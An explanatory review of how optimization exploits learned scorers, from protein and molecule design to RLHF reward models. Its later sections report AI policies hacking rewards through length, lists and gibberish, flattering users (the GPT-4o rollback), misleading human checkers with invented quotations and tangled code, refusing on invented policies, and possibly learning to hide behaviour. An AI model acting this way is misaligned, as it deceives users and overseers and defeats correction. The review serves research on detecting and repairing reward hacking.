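Designers of molecules, proteins and robots often have a fixed set of tested designs, and testing more is expensive. They can train a network to predict a design's quality, then use gradient ascent to change a design to maximize the prediction. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, explain why this often fails. Valid designs are a small fraction of possible inputs, so most changes produce inputs unlike the training data. The network overestimates the quality of some of these inputs, and gradient ascent moves the design toward them.

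Their remedy applies conservative training to designs:

1. Take a design from the data and improve its predicted score with 50 steps of gradient ascent.
2. Train the network to give the resulting design a lower score and the designs in the data higher scores, while still fitting the measured qualities.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 throughout training, so that the network keeps correcting its newest errors.
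4. To produce the final design, start from the best one in the data and take 50 steps of gradient ascent.

Training and the final search use the same number of steps, so the search should stay in the region where training has lowered inflated scores.

On seven design tasks, this method had an average normalized performance of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent. It was the only method to beat the best design in the data on every task. Plain ascent did so on five of the seven. It failed badly on the shape of a four-legged robot, scoring 0.293 when the best design in the data scored 0.565. On DNA sequences of eight letters, plain ascent did slightly better than the conservative method (0.977 against 0.945). There are only 65,536 such sequences, which leaves much less room for extreme errors than a large design space.

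These results may overstate how well all the methods perform, because each method was scored only on the best of its 128 designs per task. On three of the tasks, the "true" quality was also the output of another trained model.

Later work has moved away from simply lowering predictions. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) argues that a network can predict the data accurately and still be a poor guide to the best designs, and that training it to rank designs gives stronger guarantees. It identifies the difference between the available data and near-optimal designs as the main source of error. *ROOT* (2025) learns to turn low-value designs into high-value ones. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) describes a wider family of methods that generate promising designs directly instead of maximizing a score.

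### Checks by simulation and experiment

Therrien, Sargent and Voznyy (2024), in *Using GNN property predictors as molecule generators*, measured how much worse a predictor performs on inputs chosen by a search. Their network predicted a molecule's energy gap, which affects the colour of light it emits. Its average error on ordinary test molecules was 0.12 electronvolts (eV). They then used gradient ascent to design 300 molecules with predicted gaps close to one of three targets, and checked the gaps with density functional theory, a standard physics calculation. The average error on these molecules was about 0.8 eV, nearly seven times as large.

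Many of the worst predictions were for molecules with a bond between two oxygen atoms, including a group with predicted gaps of about 9.3 eV and calculated gaps of about 8 eV. The search was still useful, since between 34% and 50% of the designs came within 0.5 eV of their target, compared with 3% to 24% of molecules picked at random from the data. The search also allowed only chemically valid molecules, which excluded most of the nonsensical molecules that an unrestricted search could have found.

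Predictors seem more reliable when the designs come from a generative model trained to produce realistic molecules. *PropMolFlow* (2025) checked 1,000 such molecules for each property with the same kind of calculation and judged its predictor statistically reliable for some properties, including the energy gap. Repeatedly steering a generative model toward high scores can remove this advantage. *Generative design of functional organic molecules for terahertz radiation detection* (2025) reported that older predictors became unreliable as the search moved beyond their training data, so the researchers had to replace them.

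Protein design provides the clearest laboratory example of this failure. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) started from random sequences and changed them until AlphaFold2, a neural network for protein structure, predicted with high confidence that they would fold into symmetrical groups. The researchers made 150 of the designs in bacteria, and almost none were soluble enough to be useful. They suspected that the search had produced "adversarial sequences".

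They then kept the predicted shapes but used another network, ProteinMPNN, to generate new sequences for them. Of 96 new designs, bacteria produced 71 in large amounts, and at least 21 formed groups of the intended size. Seven crystal structures closely matched the predictions, so the first search had found workable shapes but unworkable sequences. A second structure predictor gave low confidence scores to most of the original sequences but passed almost all the new ones, so its errors must have differed from AlphaFold2's.

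BindCraft, a program for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, applies these lessons. It optimizes a design against one version of AlphaFold2, uses another network to rewrite the parts that do not touch the target, then checks the result with a version of AlphaFold2 that was not trained on protein complexes, according to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* (2026). BindCraft's developers report laboratory success rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target, according to the review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (2026). *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* (2026) finds that methods of this kind have so far outperformed generative models at designing such proteins, although part of the advantage may come from using the same predictor to optimize designs and to filter them.

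Without such checks, much of a search can still be wasted. In *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026), one search used 53% of its budget on a single protein framework that its predictor scored highly, but none of the resulting designs passed a second predictor. *RosettaSearch* (2026), which uses language models to propose protein sequences, found that AlphaFold-style confidence became a worse guide to quality as optimization continued. When the researchers asked a model to redesign a natural enzyme and included the enzyme's sequence in the prompt, the model sometimes returned it unchanged.

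### How far a search can go

Laboratory tests can also show where a predictor stops being useful. In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape* (2023), Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues trained networks on versions of a small protein, GB1, with one or two mutations. They used the networks to design versions with 5 to 50 mutations that should bind strongly to an antibody, then tested thousands of them in yeast. With 5 or 10 mutations, nearly all the designs from the two simplest types of network bound more strongly than the natural protein. The success rate fell sharply with more mutations, and the five 20-mutation designs they tested individually bound less strongly than the natural protein. *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data* (2021) had found a similar pattern with five GB1 designs,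 of which only the one closest to the training data was soluble.

To see why, Fahlberg and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks' predictions were similar for proteins with up to two mutations but diverged as the number of mutations grew, and some became implausibly extreme. Using the median or a low estimate from all 100 networks produced much better designs than using single networks of the same type. Combining networks worked better here than for the Hopper value functions, possibly because these networks were trained on measurements rather than on their own estimates.

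More complex networks were better at predicting the effects of four mutations but worse at designing proteins with 5, 10 or 20 mutations. As Huang and colleagues found with verifiers, accuracy on a fixed test did not predict how reliable a score would remain under optimization. Some complex networks also produced proteins with up to 50 mutations that apparently still folded but no longer bound the antibody.

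Optimized designs can work even when they are far from natural examples. In *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in the mouse embryo*, Chen, Loubiere and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-based search to design enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch genes on in particular tissues. They combined two types of model, one trained on which DNA is accessible in each tissue and one fine-tuned on a few hundred tested enhancers. The designs had no significant similarity to any sequence in the mouse or human genome, but they contained short patterns known to matter in the target tissue. All 15 were active in the intended tissue of mouse embryos. On natural sequences held out from training, as few as 70.6% of the models' positive predictions had been correct. At that rate, all 15 designs would succeed only about 0.5% of the time, so optimization does not seem to have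 made the predictions less reliable.

*GENERator* (2025) used a generative model to design DNA that controls genes in fruit fly cells. It also reported activity beyond the natural range, with the best of about 11,600 tested designs more active than the top sequences from a pool of more than 400,000 natural ones.

Chen and colleagues had less success with the narrower goal of activity in only one part of the brain. Of four designs, one was inactive, and a fault in the test DNA made another impossible to interpret. The other two were active in the forebrain as intended, but one was also strongly active in the limbs, because the researchers had not set the search to avoid activity there.

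## Audits that separate adversarial inputs from systematic biases

When a policy's score rises while its answers get worse, the reward model is overrating some of them. The cause may be adversarial inputs, as expected from the argument, or a systematic bias that was there from the start. A bias toward long answers distorts the scores of ordinary answers too. Other reward models often have the same bias, and sometimes so do the people who labelled the data. High-scoring gibberish, which is an adversarial input, almost never turns up by chance, often gets a high score from only one reward model, and looks wrong to anyone who reads it.

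### Four tests for an overrated output

Four checks help to tell these failures apart:

1. Train the reward model again on the same data with a different random seed. If the new model makes the same error, the cause probably lies in the data or the design. If it doesn't, the error was an accident of one training run.
2. Ask people to judge the output. If they overrate it too, the labels probably contain the error.
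3. Look for the error under weak optimization, such as picking the best of a few answers. A bias already affects which answer wins, whereas an adversarial input usually takes a long search.
4. Rephrase the output without changing its meaning. A score that depends on an exact string of tokens should fall, but a score for agreeing with the user should survive.

A gibberish case comes from Bukharin and colleagues, whose attack found that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward could give high scores to long answers with nonsense in the middle. A length case comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, who trained a reward model on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions. Neither team retrained these exact reward models with new seeds, so the first row below uses close substitutes: Bukharin and colleagues' artificial experiment, and summarization runs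 by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*

| Test | Nonsense inside a long answer | Preference for long answers |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | Attacks scored high on one reward model and low on a copy with another seed | Five reward models with different seeds all led to longer summaries |
| People | Human judges disagreed with the reward model on 83% of attacks | Labellers chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time |
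| Weak optimization | In the artificial experiment, even three times the best amount of ordinary training often gave good answers with minor quirks | Among eight untuned answers to one question, length and score had an average correlation of 0.72 |
| Rephrasing | Not tested, but a clean paraphrase would drop the nonsense | Not tested, but a paraphrase of equal length would still be long |

The seed result for gibberish follows partly from the design of the attack. The attack earned reward for making the two models disagree, so it could not have found an input that fooled both. Still, it uncovered a different flaw in each of three leading reward models. One overrated answers that just repeated the prompt, and another overrated answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others.

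Disagreement between reward models trained with different seeds is informative about quality only for extreme inputs. On the attacking policy's answers, the gap between the two models' scores had a correlation of −0.70 with true quality, so a large gap usually meant a bad answer. On ordinary answers, the correlation was −0.05.

Language models are a risky substitute for people in the second test. Llama 405B disagreed with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward on only 24% of the attacks against it, while human judges disagreed on 83%. For the two reward models outside the Llama family, Llama 405B disagreed on 82% and 99% of the attacks. A judge may therefore make some of the same mistakes as a reward model built from a related network.

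### How much of the reward is length

Singhal and colleagues measured what a policy gains apart from length. They sorted answers from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards within each group. Any gain that remains cannot come from a shift to longer answers. They also trained policies on a reward that ignored content altogether:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

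With a target of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer scores 0.5 and a 156-token answer scores 1, regardless of content. Language-model judges then compared each trained policy with the original.

| Data | Labels favouring the longer answer | Average length, before and after training | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
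| WebGPT (human choices) | 55.7% | 100 to 230 tokens | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (votes on technical answers) | 59.6% | 203 to 257 tokens | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (artificial preferences) | 63.1% | 59 to 94 tokens | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the labels favoured longer answers only slightly, yet length accounted for nearly all of the reward gain. The win rates are harder to interpret because the judges may also favour long answers. But length cannot fully explain the win rates. The policy rewarded only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to learn to write more descriptive ones.

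The labels only partly explain why reward models give longer answers higher scores. Removing comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often lowered the correlation between length and score on WebGPT from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had learned little once length no longer predicted the winner. On RLCD the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing worked on Stack, where the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the original model and won 57% of comparisons with the policy from ordinary training.

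During training, the reward models' confidence stayed near zero for most comparisons. Their confident predictions, including the mistaken ones, mostly followed length. A reward model can apparently turn a weak human preference for length into a strong rule because length is easier to learn than quality.

This bias does not affect every current scorer. *Reward Under Attack* made mathematical solutions wordier or more concise without changing the reasoning, and the average scores from two 7-billion-parameter process reward models changed by at most 0.04.

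### Errors that an ensemble removes

Developers can apply the seed test during training by using an ensemble. They train several reward models that differ only in their seeds, score each answer with all of them, and combine the scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The invented example below uses a multiple of 0.5.

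| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good answer | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gibberish that fools one model | 20, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | −28 |
| A padded answer that all five overrate | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean fails to reject the gibberish if one model's error is large enough. The minimum and the variance penalty both reject it, but no method rejects the padded answer, because all five models give it similarly high scores.

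Coste and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human judge. It labelled the training data for much smaller reward models, and its scores counted as true quality. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised final quality by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% when the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong. Quality never declined when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or by penalizing variance, but it did decline when they were averaged and the labels were noisy.

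Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality.

These experiments could not detect bias in the labeller, because the labeller defined quality. The wrong labels were random, so they also did not push all five models toward the same kind of answer. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five fine-tuning seeds for each of five separately pretrained networks.

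The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on both the summarization and the dialogue task, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Many of their errors were therefore not shared, so combining models into ensembles helped. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for one with different pretraining seeds.

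Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so taking the minimum score across several reward models would be meaningless. The researchers therefore added a loss term that pulled the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

The policies still exploited errors that the reward models shared. On the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training, lists made up roughly 50% of the policy's answers for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the posts. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave the policy fewer chances to be wrong.

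Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. An evaluator can also share the ensemble's errors. They used two automatic evaluators, and the one trained on the same preference data as the ensembles detected less reward hacking.

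### Sycophancy in labels and reward models

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a bias that people may share. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five AI assistants tested. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

To look for a cause, they had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data using 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these features to predict which answer people had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by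 more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but it still favored the sycophantic answer for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Crowd-workers who did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

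To get the persuasive answers, the researchers used another reward model to pick the best of 4,096 samples for each misconception, so the test measured a bias under fairly strong selection.

Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model made a policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong belief or repeat a user's mistake. However, Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and during that training it repeated users' mistakes more often and slanted its feedback more toward their opinions. Truthfulness and other qualities also earn reward, so the outcome depends on which answers the policy can produce and how developers train it.

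*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at each available stage of training. One form of sycophancy, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text and present in every version with further training. That further training includes imitation of example answers as well as preference optimization, so the result does not show that learned rewards are the only cause.

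There is little evidence from people. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed the methods of sycophancy research in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) and found that studies do not evaluate how people perceive the answers that researchers count as sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A deployed model showed this bias on a large scale in 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25 and began to withdraw the update on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company wrote that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

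The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company also believed that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and it named other possible contributors, including changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations.

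OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

Most of the evidence suggests a systematic bias rather than an adversarial input. The behaviour appeared in ordinary conversations, and the people giving feedback apparently rewarded it. An ensemble trained on the same ratings would probably have learned the same preference. Users soon noticed the problem across many conversations, even though the people who rated individual answers had liked them.

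### Policies that convince people of wrong answers

A policy might also learn to fool the people who check its work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In the first, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the policy wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one.

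Each question-answering policy was trained against one of two reward models. One reward model was trained on judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward came from a fixed rule that checked them against the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
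|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The students evaluating the trained policy's programs spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests, so they did not get lazier. The trained policies invented more convincing quotations and statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the students' tests. Policies trained on true correctness misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards seem to have caused the misleading behavior.

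However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in that paper's code. The reward models never received the story, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The policy received only the beginning of each story, which lacked the information needed to answer about 86–88% of the questions. For those questions, it could learn to make its arguments sound plausible but not to answer correctly.

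Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment for the general reward model with a newer language model, full stories and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific runs or the programming runs, although they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

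The original human results are still evidence that training can make wrong answers more persuasive to people when the reward has no access to the truth. They are poor evidence of how often this happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. Careful readers approved most of the wrong answers, so by the human test these answers are at the opposite extreme from gibberish.

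### Whether most reward hacking is bias

Most reward hacking documented in ordinary training looks more like bias than gibberish. Policies wrote longer answers, used more lists, copied more text and agreed with users. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, the training judge made much the same mix of everyday mistakes throughout the run. The strangest inputs mostly came from attacks designed to find them. In Bukharin and colleagues' artificial experiment, the designed attack met the strict standard for an adversarial input on 100% of test prompts, compared with 1.3% for prolonged ordinary training.

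This weakens the argument as a description of current practice. Its second premise requires bad inputs that outscore every good one, but a mild preference for length or lists usually only makes the policy's answers somewhat worse. The third premise, that optimization selects for whatever the score overrates, also applies to biases. A policy finds a bias more easily than an adversarial input, because its ordinary answers already vary in length and tone.

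The two failures are harder to tell apart under strong optimization, because a simple bias can produce adversarial inputs. Suppose a reward model adds one point for every 100 tokens. Among ordinary answers of 100 to 300 tokens, length makes a difference of at most two points, which a difference in quality can outweigh. But an answer padded to 3,000 tokens gets 27 more points for length than one of 300 tokens. The padded answer is unlike anything in ordinary data and is obviously bad, so it meets the definition of an adversarial input. Non-robust features in image classifiers are similar. They predict the right label on ordinary pictures but mislead the classifier when someone exaggerates them.

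Real cases give mixed results on the tests too. Reward models trained with different seeds all favoured lists, but the human labels did not. Judge models from several developers accepted the empty opening "Thought Process:" as a solution, which no person would do. Rephrasing removed 43% of the reward that a policy gained by training against the small Skywork model, but rephrasing ordinary solutions barely changed the larger version's scores. Training may have exaggerated a style too rare to matter in ordinary solutions, or the two versions may just have different flaws.

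The published record probably overstates the share of errors that are systematic biases. Researchers can easily count tokens, lists and changes of mind, but they may miss an unfamiliar exploit unless they read the outputs, as Liu and colleagues did when they found refusals based on invented policies. Most runs also stop early or use a KL penalty. Both keep the policy near ordinary text, where biases are the main errors available.

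## Remedies tested in preference training

Keeping a policy near ordinary text limits how much it can improve as well as how much it can exploit the reward model, so researchers have looked for ways to make longer training safe. Some remedies repair the reward model or change how training uses its score. Others supply fresh human labels or drop the separate reward model.

### Training a reward model on attacks against it

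*Concrete Problems* had suggested in 2016 that a reward function could search for situations that the learning system rates highly but a human would not. Paying people to check every candidate would be expensive, so Bukharin and colleagues gave the checking to a second reward model. Their method has five steps:

1. Take the reward model to be repaired, called the target, and a second reward model.
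2. Train an attacking policy with reinforcement learning. If the target scores an answer above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt, the attacker earns the target's score minus λ times the second model's score. Any other answer earns less than this.
3. Keep the attacks on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers (about two standard deviations more).
4. Pair each attack with an ordinary answer to the same prompt that the target scored above average, and label the ordinary answer as the better one.
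5. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack again.

The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, which steers the attacker toward answers to which the second model gives low scores. Suppose λ is 10 and the average score is 0. An answer that scores 3 from the first model and 1 from the second earns 3 − 10 = −7, while an answer that scores 1 and −1 earns 1 + 10 = 11. The scores differ by 2 points in both cases, but in the first case both scores are above average. When the researchers weighted the two models equally, the attack's success rate in an artificial experiment fell from 93% to 16%. Without the requirement to beat the average score, it fell to zero.

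Four human annotators then judged attacks on three leading reward models, without knowing which method had produced each answer. An attack succeeded if the annotators disagreed with the reward model about which of two answers was better.

| Reward model | Trained attacker | Prolonged ordinary training | Replacing words with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
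| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The annotators saw only about 50 pairs per method, so the smaller differences mean little, but the gap between the trained attacker and everything else is far too large to be due to chance.

### Longer training, but not much better answers

Bukharin and colleagues tested the repair by training 8-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences and optimizing a policy of the same size against them. The policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps with the repaired model as with a conventional one, though the paper's introduction gives only the higher figure. Results with the conventional model peaked at about step 80, so with the repaired model the policy improved until somewhere between step 160 and step 240.

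However, in the artificial experiment, where the researchers could measure quality directly, the repair raised peak quality only slightly and mainly prevented the later decline. A developer who knew when to stop conventional training would have got nearly the same policy, so the repair is most useful to developers who cannot tell when quality has peaked. The whole process also took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

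This defence did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, unlike many defences for image classifiers. The reward model's score on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, with a small loss on easy chat questions and a larger gain on hard ones.

After two rounds, the attack stopped working. This is encouraging, because a couple of thousand examples corrected a much larger family of errors. But the test used the same attack as the training, and published image defences have often withstood familiar attacks and then failed against new ones. The training also does not correct errors that both reward models share. Adding more than about 1,000 examples of the same kind made the final policy worse, probably because the attacks were too similar to one another.

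A much simpler method came fairly close to matching the attacks. It adds comparisons in which the worse answer is a good answer to a different prompt, so the reward model learns to score irrelevant answers lower. Training was less stable than with the attacks, but developers could use both.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar benefits from combining several kinds of adversarial training. Policies with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters stayed closer to the reference model when trained against reward models hardened this way. In one comparison scored by a judge model, the 8-billion-parameter policy won 57.7% of the time and the original model won 37.3%. Stronger adversarial training reduced drift further but did not significantly improve the answers.

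Less drift does not prove that the policy is exploiting the reward model less. A reward model that gives similar scores to all answers moves the policy less, because shrinking every score has the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty. The judge's preferences are better evidence than drift, provided that the judge does not share the reward model's errors.

### Building failures one token at a time

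Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for failures without a second reward model or an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, they start with a language model trained on preference data with the labels swapped, so it tends to write bad answers. At each position, they take its most likely next tokens and choose the one the reward model scores highest, with some allowance for fluency. The result should still be a bad answer, but with a high score. They find underrated good answers the same way, using a model that writes good answers and choosing the tokens with the lowest scores.

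They did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already fitted best (about 2,100 in one data set and 3,800 in the other), because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence it most. They kept only the new answers that reversed the reward model's ranking, added them to the training data with the correct ranking, and retrained the reward model.

The test used four kinds of edit: padding the answer, capitalizing harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. On average, the edits reduced accuracy less in the retrained models than in conventional ones. Retraining preserved accuracy on unedited answers and the quality of policies trained with the new scores.

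The method had its clearest advantage in finding underrated good answers, few of which were found by random edits or prompts based on known weaknesses. Those simpler techniques did about as well as the method at finding overrated bad answers, which are the ones a policy would exploit. The test also uses four fixed edits, so it does not show how well the retrained models would withstand a new search. Pathmanathan and Huang present their method as one to combine with others rather than a complete solution.

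### Penalizing doubt and stopping early

Developers can also change how training uses the reward model's score without changing the model itself. An uncertainty penalty, which lowers the reward when several reward models disagree, can reject gibberish but may misrank ordinary answers. Suppose a good answer has an average score of 1.2 and a disagreement of 0.6, while a slightly worse one has 1.0 and 0.2. If the penalty equals the disagreement, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.8, and training favours the worse answer.

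Among ordinary answers, disagreement only weakly indicates a bad answer, so it does not justify such mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues therefore concluded that penalizing disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise. When they tried an uncertainty penalty for comparison, training was less stable than with their repaired reward model.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that the KL penalty restricts the policy too much because it limits even harmless changes in wording. The paper proposes penalizing unusual values of the reward model's internal features instead. Training has compressed these features to keep mainly what predicts human preferences, so the policy can reword its answers freely as long as the features stay within their usual range. An exploit with normal-looking features would presumably escape the penalty.

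*IR$^3$* (2026) starts from a model that has already learned to exploit its reward. It estimates the reward the model is optimizing and splits it into a clean part and a hacking part. To retrain the model, developers can reward only the clean part, subtract the hacking part, cap the hacking part, or fine-tune on answers that score well on the clean part alone. Both parts are themselves learned, so a model trained for long enough could exploit errors in the split.

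Early stopping is the simplest remedy and requires no extra training, but the developer needs some measure of true quality to choose when to stop, because the training score keeps rising. In Yang and colleagues' rubric experiments, scores from a stronger judge showed when quality peaked. This check would have failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the stronger judge also gave the invented refusals high scores.

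### Whether fresh labels are enough

Continued human feedback has an advantage over all these methods because it can correct exploits that no one predicted. Commenters on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay from FAR.AI, disagreed about how far this advantage goes.

A critic of the essay argued that, with continued feedback, the reward model in standard preference training only has to be right about the current policy's answers and doesn't need to be robust. Each batch of labels would correct the latest exploit and make a bit more optimization safe, so developers with a less robust model would just need more labels. The critic expected the number of labels to stay manageable, because larger models had been learning from fewer of them and companies had strong commercial reasons to reduce the number further.

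Adam Gleave of FAR.AI accepted much of this but replied that the number of labels might grow exponentially. Suppose a bad answer can use any combination of 20 tricks, and the reward model overrates all of them. Twenty labels are enough if correcting one example of a trick removes it everywhere, but people need about a million if each label corrects only one exact combination. With 40 tricks, they would need about a trillion. Gleave argued that at that point developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy's answers directly.

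Gleave also pointed out that adversarial training has made models harder to attack without making them secure. Preference training with fresh labels is a kind of adversarial training in which the policy is the attacker, and Gleave saw no reason for it to work better than the deliberate kind. In the essay's example from Go, an adversary could beat the original KataGo reliably after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's own training time. The attack still worked against a version hardened against an earlier attack, but it needed 6%, about 20 times as much training.

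The critic answered that nobody needs security against every possible attack. A Go adversary can train indefinitely against a frozen opponent, whereas a policy faces a given reward model only until the next update. This is a good reply when updates are frequent. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents support it, since they persistently exploited frozen reward models but recovered when comparisons continued. Bukharin and colleagues' results also favour the critic, because two rounds of about 1,000 examples were enough to stop an attack that had almost always worked. Those examples must have corrected errors beyond the ones labelled, or the attacker would easily have found more.

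Gleave's stronger point is that collecting labels during training is slow and awkward, and developers seem to do as little of it as possible. Current methods may need few labels because they mostly bring out abilities that a language model already has. Teaching a model to outperform people would take much longer training, and Gleave expected the policy to find exploits faster than people could label them. The critic thought a language model might already have the necessary abilities, in which case training would not have to change much.

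For fresh labels to help, people must also recognize the exploit. Both sides agreed on this, although the critic treated it as a separate problem. It is already a problem in practice. Readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved most of the wrong answers, and users apparently rewarded GPT-4o's flattery. More labels from the same people would have reinforced those errors.

The two sides also disagreed about how bad a failure would be. The critic expected it to be harmless and to show up early, as a model that did not work very well. Gleave granted that, at worst, ordinary preference training might jump from one exploit to another without ever settling, which would be useless but probably not dangerous. He worried mainly that rewarding bad behaviour for a while could leave something in the model, and that later corrections would teach the model to hide it instead of removing it. Neither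 side offered measurements of this, or of how the number of labels needed grows with the difficulty of the task.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

The critic also noted that a new method, direct preference optimization (DPO), did not need a separate reward model at all. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which also works in reverse: any policy π is the best one for some reward, namely

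r(y) = β log(π(y) / ρ(y)) + β log Z,

where ρ is the reference model. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss. Both answers in a comparison have the same β log Z, so it cancels and leaves

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / ρ(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / ρ(rejected))).

Training adjusts the policy directly until it makes the human choices probable. It does not use a separate score or have the policy generate answers to raise one.

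Gleave suspected that the problem had only moved from an explicit reward to an implicit one. The loss supports this suspicion, because it depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 1% and the rejected one to 0.01%. The loss falls, because the preferred answer is now 100 times as likely as the rejected one. Yet the policy now produces the preferred answer only a tenth as often as before, and answers that no one has compared have risen from 80% to nearly 99% of its output.

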